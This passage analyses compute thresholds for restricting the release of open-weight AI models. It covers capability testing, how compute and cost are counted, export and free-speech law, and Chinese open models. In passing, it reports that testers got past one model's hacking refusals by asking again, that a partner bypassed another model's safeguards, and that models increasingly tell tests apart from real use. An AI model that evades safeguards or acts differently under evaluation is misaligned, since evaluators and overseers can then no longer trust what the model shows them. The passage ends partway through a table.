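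On AISI's simulated company network, V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. DeepSeek's report gives V4-Pro an active parameter count less than half of K3's. If each model was trained on between 15.6 and 36 trillion tokens, V4-Pro took 0.5 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and K3 took about twice as much. K3 did better than V4-Pro with more compute, as a supporter of thresholds would expect. But K3 is about three months newer, so better methods could explain some or all of the difference.

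An earlier pair of models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, is more informative because both took about the same compute to train, roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. CAISI tested later versions of both, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1, on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and found K2 Thinking only modestly better than V3.1. This fits the idea that compute roughly determines a model's capability, though a single pair is weak evidence.

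General ability doesn't reliably predict hacking ability either. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model equal to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking, so it was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. K3 is near the top of general indexes but well behind in hacking. A regulator who uses compute to find models with dangerous hacking ability therefore has to accept error from two loose relationships, one between compute and general ability and the other between general ability and hacking.

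The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it overstates the models' abilities. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warns against drawing conclusions from these tests about other abilities, such as biology.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

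A test on release day measures what a model can do with the tools available then. People can later run the published weights for longer, connect them to better software, or fine-tune them on new data, including the answers of stronger models. If users found gains as large as the 5- to 20-fold ones that Heim and Koessler cite, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like one that would have needed 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP with the original methods, while its official training compute would still be 10^25 FLOP.

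Closed models also improve after release, but their developers can test them again and restrict them. For open weights, the regulator has to allow for later improvements before release. It could set a lower compute limit, or require the model to pass tests by a margin after testers have fine-tuned it and let it use a large number of tokens.

AISI plots progress through the network against tokens spent, and the shape of the curve helps in judging how much room is needed. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so more tokens alone would probably not have taken it much further. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. The difference matters for open weights because a human attacker could supply the plan.

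Capability gains found after a model's release matter less if stronger open models appear in the meantime. By the time someone has worked out how to get the most from K3, an attacker may prefer its successor, and the marginal risk of having published K3 will be small. This argument doesn't apply to the first open model to reach a dangerous level of capability.

One of Hooker's objections is weaker for models whose weights are published. Hooker pointed out that a threshold treats two models trained with equal compute alike, even if only one has had safety training and is therefore much safer. This is a fair complaint about closed models, but anyone can remove the safety training from an open-weight model, so the two end up about equally dangerous. V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals just by asking again.

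Tests can also miss dangerous models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) suggests that evaluations are better at detecting danger than at establishing safety. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. This is a good reason not to rely on a narrow pass, but it doesn't justify preferring compute, which is even less informative about what a particular model can do.

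### Why false alarms matter less for a testing rule

Defenders of thresholds can reasonably answer most of these objections by saying that training compute is only a first screen. Heim and Koessler say Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. Ansari thinks training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, but still finds it useful for this initial screening. A first screen has to catch nearly all the dangerous models, but it can also catch many harmless ones as long as a better test follows.

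This answer works much better for a testing rule than for a ban. If the rule applies to a harmless model, testing delays the release by some weeks and costs the developer some money, whereas a ban keeps the weights from the public for as long as it lasts. Ten attempts at AISI's network cost under $1,000 in computing, though the experts who design the tests and remove the safeguards cost far more.

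The difference affects where to put the threshold. With the same thousandfold ratio of harm to benefit as before, a ban is worthwhile only for models with more than about a one in a thousand chance of being dangerous. Now suppose that a test costs a hundredth of a harmless model's benefit and catches nine dangerous models in ten. Testing is worthwhile once the chance exceeds

0.01 / (0.9 × 1,000), or about 1 in 90,000.

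The numbers are invented, but a testing rule can reasonably use a much lower threshold than a ban, and a lower threshold misses fewer dangerous models. Someone designing a ban has to choose between blocking many harmless models and setting the threshold so high that an efficient model like GPT-5 falls below it.

A low threshold could cover hundreds of models a year, too many for a government with a small staff to test thoroughly. Even then, no practical compute threshold for general models will cover a dangerous protein model. Regulating protein models would need a separate trigger based on the training data or the model's purpose.

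### Data that would settle the matter

The most useful study would run the same dangerous-capability tests on several dozen open-weight models whose developers disclose their training compute, from about 10^23 FLOP to the largest available. It would have to include models well below every existing threshold, because testing only large models cannot reveal dangerous models that a threshold misses. The testers would remove each model's safeguards, fine-tune it for the task and test it with several amounts of inference compute. Anyone could then count the harmless models above any proposed threshold and the dangerous ones below it.

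The sample should include old and new models with similar compute, and models of different sizes from the same month. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the newest models are dangerous because of their compute or their methods. If compute still predicted danger among models of the same age, with few exceptions, the case for a threshold would be much stronger. A regulator would do better to select models by a quick capability test if the most dangerous ones were found at every level of compute.

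Testers should also evaluate the same weights again a year later, using newer software and fine-tuning methods. The change in scores would show how much release-day tests understate the eventual risk, and therefore how much margin a rule on publication needs. Retesting is easy with open weights because the old model remains available.

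## How training compute and cost are counted

Whether a model exceeds 10^26 FLOP can depend on which of its developer's computations count. A developer may abandon several training runs, use one model to generate training data (synthetic data) for another, and start from weights that a different company published. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for adding up this compute. Most published estimates cover only the final run of the first and largest stage of training, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation.

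The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it counts training compute under the EU AI Act. They don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers. Outside experts including Erben, Negele and Heim proposed a narrower count in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), a study for the Commission's research centre.

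### Failed runs, synthetic data and teachers

The Commission does not count failed experiments or research that improves a model only through what the staff learn from it. Erben and colleagues also leave out abandoned runs, which they see as contributing to the field in general. The compute left out can be large. According to Manning's *Appendix C. Practical Issues*, part of a book on the later stages of training, developing a training recipe takes 10 to 100 times as much compute as the final few runs.

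Whether to count failed runs depends on the purpose of the threshold. If compute is a proxy for what the weights can do, failed runs are irrelevant, and counting them would give the same model a higher total if its developer had more failures. If the aim is to measure how hard the model is to reproduce, failed runs matter, because a newcomer may have to repeat many of them. Excluding them also gives developers a reason to label useful work as an experiment. Keeping the records is feasible. *A Full Accounting of Models GPU Use* describes researchers who monitored five stages of development and logged experiments separately from final runs.

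For synthetic data, the Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including samples the developer discards. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used to generate publicly available data does not count. Generating synthetic data can take about as much compute as a training run. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to generate one token, so 2 × 10^25 FLOP produces 100 trillion tokens, or 10 trillion after the developer discards 90% of them.

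Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, partly because a company that made such data would otherwise have a higher total than one that bought it. They acknowledge that the Act lists synthetic data among the things to count. They would include the compute used to generate data that is useful only to the model in training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took roughly 500 times as much compute as learning from it, so counting only the learning would have left out nearly all of the compute.

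Neither proposal counts the compute used to train a teacher model. Suppose a company trains a private model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it to generate 10 trillion tokens of training data for a smaller one. If the teacher uses 200 billion parameters per token, generating them takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens takes another 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the European threshold, although its abilities come partly from a model far above the American one.

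This is a serious gap for a release limit, but adding the teacher's whole training run would be a crude remedy, because every student would be assigned the full 5 × 10^26 FLOP, including small ones that learned little. New York's original RAISE Act took another approach. It covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost at least $5 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators dropped that clause in the amended act, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

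### Building on someone else's weights

If the original developer trains a model further, even after release, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old total. If a different company trains it further, that company takes on a developer's duties only when its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

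Two sets of weights that took the same compute to train can therefore be treated differently. Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later trains it with another 2 × 10^25, bringing its total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above a 10^26 threshold. An unrelated developer who does the same further training on the published weights acquires no duties, because that training used less than a third of the original compute.

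The one-third rule also requires the second company to know how much compute the first one used. If it doesn't know and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the most advanced models. A developer that keeps its training compute secret may therefore make the rule stricter for companies that build on its model.

The Commission accepts that few modifications now use as much as one third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, one third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or $26 million of chip time at $2.95 an hour. The threshold therefore exempts nearly everyone who adapts an open-weight model to a language or a profession, as well as anyone who removes a model's safeguards.

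The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. This counting rule doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models, or settle whether the original run counts when another company carried it out. But the law's definition of a frontier developer covers only those who have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model, so someone who adds a little training to another company's very large model is probably outside the law.

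### Leaving out what is already public

A regulator could ignore all the compute used to produce resources that were already public, such as open weights and datasets, and count nearly all the other compute the developer used, including on failed runs. The count for a company that started from an open-weight model would then begin at zero.

This is practical because the company often can't find out what others spent, and because a small group could keep working with the largest open models. It also fits the idea of marginal risk, since withholding the new version prevents only the harm that comes from what the company added. If a publication limit of 10^26 FLOP had no such exemption, then once a model above the limit was public, nobody could lawfully publish a version adapted to Welsh, even though anyone could download the original and adapt it themselves.

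The drawback is that a model's abilities don't depend on who supplied the compute. Three companies could train a model in turn, each using 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishing the weights for the next to build on. The third would release a model trained with a total of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, though no company had crossed a limit of 10^26. Treating formal partners as a single developer would stop companies from arranging this together, but it wouldn't stop unconnected companies from doing it one after another. The one-third rule has the same weakness to a lesser degree if each developer compares its own compute with that of the model it started from.

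A better rule for limiting releases would probably count the compute inherited from the original model but exempt small modifications. The exemption should depend on what a modification does as well as its size, since one that takes little compute can still be dangerous.

### One model under several rules

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a base model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A second company trains it further with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, using private synthetic data that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to generate, and wants to publish the resulting weights.

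| What counts | Total (FLOP) | Threshold of 10^25 | Threshold of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the base model's main run only | 6 × 10^25 | above | below |
| all training, by either company | 9 × 10^25 | above | below |
| all training and the synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^26 | above | above |
| the second company's training and data | 5 × 10^25 | above | below |
| the second company's training only | 3 × 10^25 | above | below |

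The second company's training alone uses more than a third of the base model's compute, which is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so under the Commission's rules it has to notify the Commission and meet the duties for models with systemic risk. The cumulative total, in the third row, is eleven times the European threshold.

If others could reuse the synthetic data, Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate it and count 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That total would put the model above the current European threshold but below the 10^26 FLOP they recommend instead.

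The result under SB 53 is less certain. The two companies' training totals less than 10^26 FLOP, so the model is a frontier model only if the base model and the synthetic data both count. Even then, the second company wouldn't be a frontier developer, because it has used only 5 × 10^25 FLOP itself. Applying the exemption for public resources also gives 5 × 10^25 FLOP, unless the company ran failed experiments too. If those took more than another 5 × 10^25 FLOP, its total would pass 10^26.

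A ban on publishing models above 10^26 FLOP would therefore block this model under only one of the five counts. If the company published its synthetic data, the Commission would exclude the compute used to generate it, and that count would fall below the threshold, to 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The margin of error allowed in an estimate can determine whether a model is reported as above or below a limit. The European Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%. If a regulator allowed the same margin around a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a developer could report 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP in good faith when the true total was 1.1 × 10^26. A ban with severe penalties would need a stricter measurement standard or a rule for borderline cases.

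### Counting in dollars

A cost threshold has all these problems and also requires deciding how to price a chip-hour. At the speed Meta got from its H100s, the second company's 5 × 10^25 FLOP takes 34.7 million chip-hours. The company might rent the chips, or it might own them and charge the project a share of their purchase price.

An H100 cost about $31,250 in 2025. That is 89 cents an hour if the chip runs constantly for four years, or $1.78 if it runs for two, excluding electricity, buildings and maintenance. The last row of the table below is an invented estimate of the full research cost. It adds experiments that use twice as much compute as the counted work, and 100 staff who cost $500,000 each.

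| Method | Cost of the second company's work |
|---|---|
| share of chip purchase, four-year life | $31 million |
| share of chip purchase, two-year life | $62 million |
| rental at $2 an hour | $69 million |
| rental at $2.95 an hour | $102 million |
| rental at $2.95, plus experiments and staff | about $360 million |

A $100 million limit would allow publication under the first three methods and forbid it under the last two. Including the base model's training at $2.95 an hour would add $123 million, even though the second company got the weights for free.

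Rental price is the fairest of these measures for comparing companies, because it doesn't depend on whether they own their chips or how quickly they write them off. Full research cost is closer to what an independent group would have to spend, but it is the hardest to check. Developers that run several projects at once can also divide shared costs among them as they like.

A fixed dollar limit also lets through larger models as computation gets cheaper. With h again as the yearly improvement in the compute a dollar buys, a limit that allows F₀ FLOP today will allow

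F₀ × h^t

after t years. At $2.95 an hour, $100 million buys 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If h is 1.3, the same sum will buy 1.8 × 10^26 in five years. A limit written to stop models half the size of the American threshold would then allow models well above it. A limit fixed in FLOP wouldn't drift in this way.

However, prices can also rise. In October 2025, a one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour, so $100 million bought 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A dollar limit based on H100 rents would have become over 40% stricter in about a year because chips were scarce, although scarcity doesn't affect how dangerous a model is.

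New York's original RAISE Act applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute. Cooley reports that the amended version dropped the cost threshold for models and, like California's law, uses annual revenue to identify large developers. The amended act takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### Estimates from outside

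When a developer doesn't disclose its training compute, outsiders estimate it from whatever they know. If they know a model's size and the number of training tokens, they can use the formula C = 6ND. Otherwise they start from the hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of a chip × share of that speed achieved

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how its researchers estimate training compute when details are missing. They might infer the type of chip from the company and the year, for example, or the length of a run from similar runs. The number format also affects the estimate, because a chip can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

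When developers fully disclose the inputs, the two methods agree fairly well. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work in which the estimates differed by at most a factor of two, even though the researchers had to guess some inputs.

The error grows quickly as less information is available. Suppose outsiders know that a company trained a model on 16,000 H100s for somewhere between 60 and 120 days. Erben and colleagues say that chips usually achieve 20% to 60% of their peak speed. The estimate then ranges from 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to just under 10^26, a sixfold range that covers nearly the whole gap between the European and American thresholds. Published estimates for GPT-4.5, about which OpenAI disclosed very little, differ by a factor of sixty.

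Outsiders can determine the number of parameters from open weights but not the number of training tokens, so the estimate for Kimi K3 is a range. They also can't see how much compute went into private synthetic data, later training or failed runs. Their estimates are therefore closest to the totals produced by the narrowest counting rules, and a regulator that adopts a broad rule will need the developer's records.

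Forecasts of how many models a threshold will cover depend on how compute is counted. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) assume that 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 trains models that companies release, with the rest going to research, serving customers and other uses. They don't count models that other companies modify, so a rule that adds the original model's training compute to the modified model's total could cover many more models than they predict.

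Erben and colleagues want developers to report both the hardware estimate and the 6ND estimate, so that a regulator can look for discrepancies. This would catch careless mistakes, but a dishonest developer could make the two estimates agree. Billing records from the company that rents out the chips would be a more independent check, unless that company is also the developer. Training spread over many sites may also be harder to detect.

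## Whether one country could enforce a limit

A government that wants to keep powerful weights private needs legal authority over its own developers, and it has very little authority over foreign ones. Restricting domestic developers and restricting foreign ones are both serious problems for the United States, because its constitution strongly protects publishers and the best open-weight models now come from China.

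### Published information in export law

American export law is the existing tool closest to a release limit. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to export certain goods, software or technology that have both civilian and military uses. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

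But the department's export rules don't cover published information. Under *§ 734.7 Published* (eCFR), technology or software counts as published when anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction, and posting it on an open website is enough. A company might therefore need a licence to email a controlled file to one customer in Shanghai but not to post the same file publicly.

This exemption may not cover a new model's weights. Some open-weight models come with restrictive licences, and WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) warned that a similar exemption in the since-withdrawn 2025 export rule on weights could depend on a model's licence terms. The regulation also refers to information that "has been made available", so it is unclear whether the exemption covers the first posting of weights. On a similar question, an older official guide, *15 C.F.R. Supplement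 No. 1 to Part 734*, said that a researcher needed no export licence to send a paper to a foreign journal, because the rules didn't cover technology that the transaction itself made public.

The Commerce Department has already made two exceptions to the exemption. It still controls some published encryption software, as well as published files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun. The gun clause is a plausible model for a release limit because it covers only ready-to-use files. A clause on weights could likewise cover files that are ready to run, but not research papers or training methods.

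Such a clause would still work very differently from a licence to ship goods. A chip exporter names the buyer, the destination and the intended use, so the department can approve a hospital in Japan and refuse an army laboratory in China. Someone who publishes weights has no particular recipient to name. Because a public website can't reliably keep foreigners out, the department could only allow publication to everyone or forbid it entirely, and an export rule would then restrict what Americans may publish to one another.

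The 2018 Act also requires agencies to weigh three factors when considering a control on an emerging technology: how the technology is developing abroad, how the control would affect its development at home, and how well the control would limit its spread. Cremean (2025), who discusses these factors in *AI Export Controls*, thinks many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that this is why agencies have imposed so few. But Cremean finds that courts tend to uphold agencies' export decisions, so a judge might not stop an agency that weighed the factors badly.

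### The directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

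The government acted after one of Anthropic's partners, reportedly Amazon, found a way past Fable's safeguards against hacking. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said it had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which were also present in other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips to China, but never one that applied to every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the 2018 Act that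 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and it is a poor fit for a restriction that also covers users in Canada.

The weakest part of the directive was the claim that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The Commerce Department had said in three published opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software generally isn't an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, a change that would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

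Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or code. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on Fable's answers, but the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner object code (the version of a program that a machine runs) as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it.

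A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic's foreign staff and a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models, which had lasted 18 days (*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Cyber Security News, 2026). The withdrawal probably left the court with little to decide.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the controls were hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. That may be right, but Cody also reports that Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards before the controls ended, so they may have ended because the government got what it wanted.

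The episode shows that the US government can make an American company withdraw a closed model within hours, by secret letter and on doubtful legal authority. It shows much less about the government's power to control weights, because both models' weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits weights better than it fits remote access, because weights are the technology itself. According to the Harvard essay, giving a foreigner access to weights probably counts as releasing technology. Commerce would therefore have a stronger case if it stopped a company from sending private weights to a foreign customer.

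The exemption makes publication harder to stop. If Anthropic had announced that it would post Fable's weights online, Commerce could have sent the same letter and argued that the weights were not yet public. Anthropic could have answered that posting the weights would take them outside the rules. The directive does not show who would have won. Once the weights were online, a letter could have achieved very little.

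### When code and data count as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. Courts are more suspicious of a "prior restraint", an order or licensing rule that stops people from publishing, than of a penalty for harm caused by what they publish. A release limit would be a prior restraint on speech only if model weights count as speech.

The closest precedents are about encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software, and counted posting it online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish its source code, the version that people write and read. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, two to one. It held that programmers use source code to explain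 ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for decisions and didn't provide adequate review by a court.

*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and no higher court ruled on the question. The panel had also declined to decide whether object code would get the same protection as source code.

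Another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid. In a similar case in 1996, a trial judge had let the government stop Philip Karn from exporting a disk of encryption programs, even though it had allowed him to export a book containing the same programs.

These cases established that source code can be speech, but the government can still sometimes restrict it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order forbidding a magazine to post a program that unlocked DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech but found that the order targeted what the program did when run. This is probably the best precedent for supporters of a release limit, who also object to what people can do with a file rather than to any opinion in it.

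Weights resemble object code more than source code. Nobody writes them by hand, and even specialists can read very little in them. But the Supreme Court said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about doctors' prescription records, that creating and distributing information is speech. Weights are data that researchers publish for other researchers to study. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) both treat whether weights count as speech as an open question.

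The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) to NTIA argues that the First Amendment constrains limits on publishing open models. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think it probably doesn't protect weights, but still class a restriction on open release as a prior restraint. Scher is also the lead author of MIRI's proposed ban on large training runs, so this view doesn't come from a general opposition to regulation.

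### A licensing rule that might survive in court

Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights count as speech. The usual model for these protections is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about a state board that censored films. The Supreme Court allowed review before publication only if the censor decided quickly, a court could rule promptly, and the censor had to go to court and prove its case.

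For weights, this would mean giving testers a short fixed period, perhaps 30 days, after which the developer could publish unless the government had asked a judge for an order and shown evidence that the particular model was dangerous. Anthropic's suggestion that an agency should have to go to court before blocking a model would fit this pattern, but an indefinite licence requirement imposed by secret letter would not.

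A compute threshold has one legal advantage, which is that it is a number, so an official can't use it to punish a company for its politics, and it doesn't depend on the content of a model's output. Courts are usually more lenient with such rules. They ask whether the harm is real, whether the rule would materially reduce it, and whether the rule serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

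A flat ban above a compute limit could easily fail those tests, because it would block many harmless models. A testing rule would do better, but officials would have to judge what information each model can provide about, say, viruses. That would give them more discretion and might lead a court to apply a stricter standard. The safest design may be to use compute only to select models for review, and to require specific evidence before the government can stop a release.

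If anyone can download an equally capable Chinese model, the government will struggle to show that barring an American developer from publishing its own reduces the harm. The government could show this much more easily for a model with a dangerous ability that no public model has.

### Washington and Chinese open-weight models

American officials have spent much of 2026 discussing how to restrict Chinese models but have done little so far. The discussion reversed an earlier position. In August 2025, White House adviser Michael Kratsios, who later accused Moonshot of copying Fable, suggested that the United States should export open-weight models rather than restrict them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

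By June 2026, a panel of US government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 in July revived the idea. A White House official said that Moonshot had built K3 by using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models. Nvidia's chief executive disputed this at the time (Stan, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). Besides blacklisting and sanctions, the administration was considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes milder options, such as limits on government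 purchases and official security warnings.

These measures would do different things:

| Measure | Direct effect | What it would leave untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | American suppliers need a licence to sell to the developer | weights already online |
| Sanctions | Americans can't do business with the developer | users in other countries |
| Liability for hosting | American cloud companies stop offering the model | private copies and foreign hosts |
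| Limits on government purchases | agencies and perhaps their contractors avoid the model | everyone else |

None of them would stop a Chinese company from publishing model weights. They make more sense as protection against hidden flaws in Chinese models or dependence on Chinese suppliers than as protection against misuse. A criminal in another country could still download K3 and attack an American hospital, while the hospital's own security staff might lose access to it.

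An exception for information might also limit sanctions. The law behind most American sanctions bars the president from using it to restrict "informational materials", and according to the Harvard essay, the customer who sued over Fable invoked this exception. An American who wanted to download free Chinese weights could try the same argument, though no court has ruled on it.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Most people use the largest models through a hosting company, which can serve as a chokepoint, but smaller models run on a single computer and have no equivalent.

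By mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Zhou sees a narrower policy emerging, made up of procurement bans, support for American open models, and technical defences by AI companies. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing the record of a conversation. Such edits had made Claude's reasoning easier to extract. A general ban was still hypothetical on 4 November, when Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what one would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

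### Whether China will restrict publication

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. Washington can't do this. China also has experience of reviewing models in advance. By the end of 2025, more than 700 models had completed the security filing that China requires before a company offers a model to the public, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*.

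Signs of a change appeared in July 2026. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, to discuss restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models and toughening penalties for stealing AI technology. It links their concern partly to American models such as Mythos. Analysts quoted in Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) warned that new rules might be imminent.

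Nine days later, China's leader Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Some observers took this as a promise to keep publishing. Webster disagrees, because Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable and ended by warning about loss of control. The Chinese government has long insisted on both development and security, and Webster thinks it hasn't yet decided how to balance them for open weights.

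Beijing let companies publish DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials presumably didn't think those models unacceptably dangerous. These decisions are better evidence of officials' views than their leaders' statements. Openness also clearly benefits China by winning goodwill and customers abroad, helping start-ups attract investors and staff, and undercutting American companies' prices. Chinese developers are short of chips, and publishing weights partly gets around the shortage by letting users run the models on their own hardware.

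According to Webster, the Chinese government is unlikely to start restricting open models out of fear that dissidents would use them, because it already watches the platforms on which dissidents would have to organise. A serious hacking threat to China itself is a more plausible reason. So far, the government has had reason to tolerate Chinese open models because they have been well behind the best American ones at hacking, but that reason gets weaker with every release. If the threat became serious, China could restrict publication for its own protection, without any agreement with the United States.

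The July talks had not stopped publication by late September, when *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open models. In October the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, still treated closure as an open question in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, which considers what it would mean for countries that want AI under their own control. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are still Chinese, but this is only weak evidence about current policy, since models already online would keep their lead for some months after a clampdown.

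### How much time a national limit would gain

Suppose a new ability first appears in a closed American model. Let d be the number of months before an American developer would publish weights with the same ability, and f the number of months before a foreign developer would. A limit that binds only Americans delays public access by

f − d months,

or by nothing if f is no larger than d.

An American limit would delay public access to a model's capabilities only until a foreign open model matched them. The measured lag of foreign open models is roughly four to eight months, so the limit would cause a delay of that length if the American company would otherwise have published its best model immediately, and of two months at most if it would have waited six months.

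Today f is smaller than d for most abilities, because the best open models are Chinese. An American limit would therefore gain little or no time. It would matter if an American developer decided to publish a model close to the frontier, as Meta planned to do with the successor to Muse Spark 1.1. It could also matter for a particular skill in which Chinese models are further behind than they are overall.

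Even if a US limit didn't delay the release of dangerous models, it would still push American users towards Chinese ones. Hedlin argues that the United States should instead make safer open-weight models a national priority, or it will cede open-weight development to China. Better American models might mean fewer people use dangerous Chinese ones, though the Chinese models would still be available.

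The two delays also affect each other. Foreign developers can learn from American weights and distil them freely, so withholding those weights might make f a little longer. A government with a large market also has some influence over foreign developers. The European Union can fine one that wants customers there, but it has little influence over one that gives its weights away and has no business in Europe.

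### Chip controls and agreements

Supporters of a limit can answer that policy can change the size of the gap between American and Chinese models. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China. If the controls make computation more expensive for Chinese developers, they will take longer to match American models, and withholding American weights will gain more time.

The earlier formula for the cost of reproducing a model gives a rough idea of how much. If controls multiply a follower's cost of computation by k, they lengthen its wait by

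ln(k) / ln(ah) years,

where a and h are again the yearly improvements in algorithms and hardware, and h is 1.3.

| Increase in the follower's costs | a = 3 | a = 6 | a = 10 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
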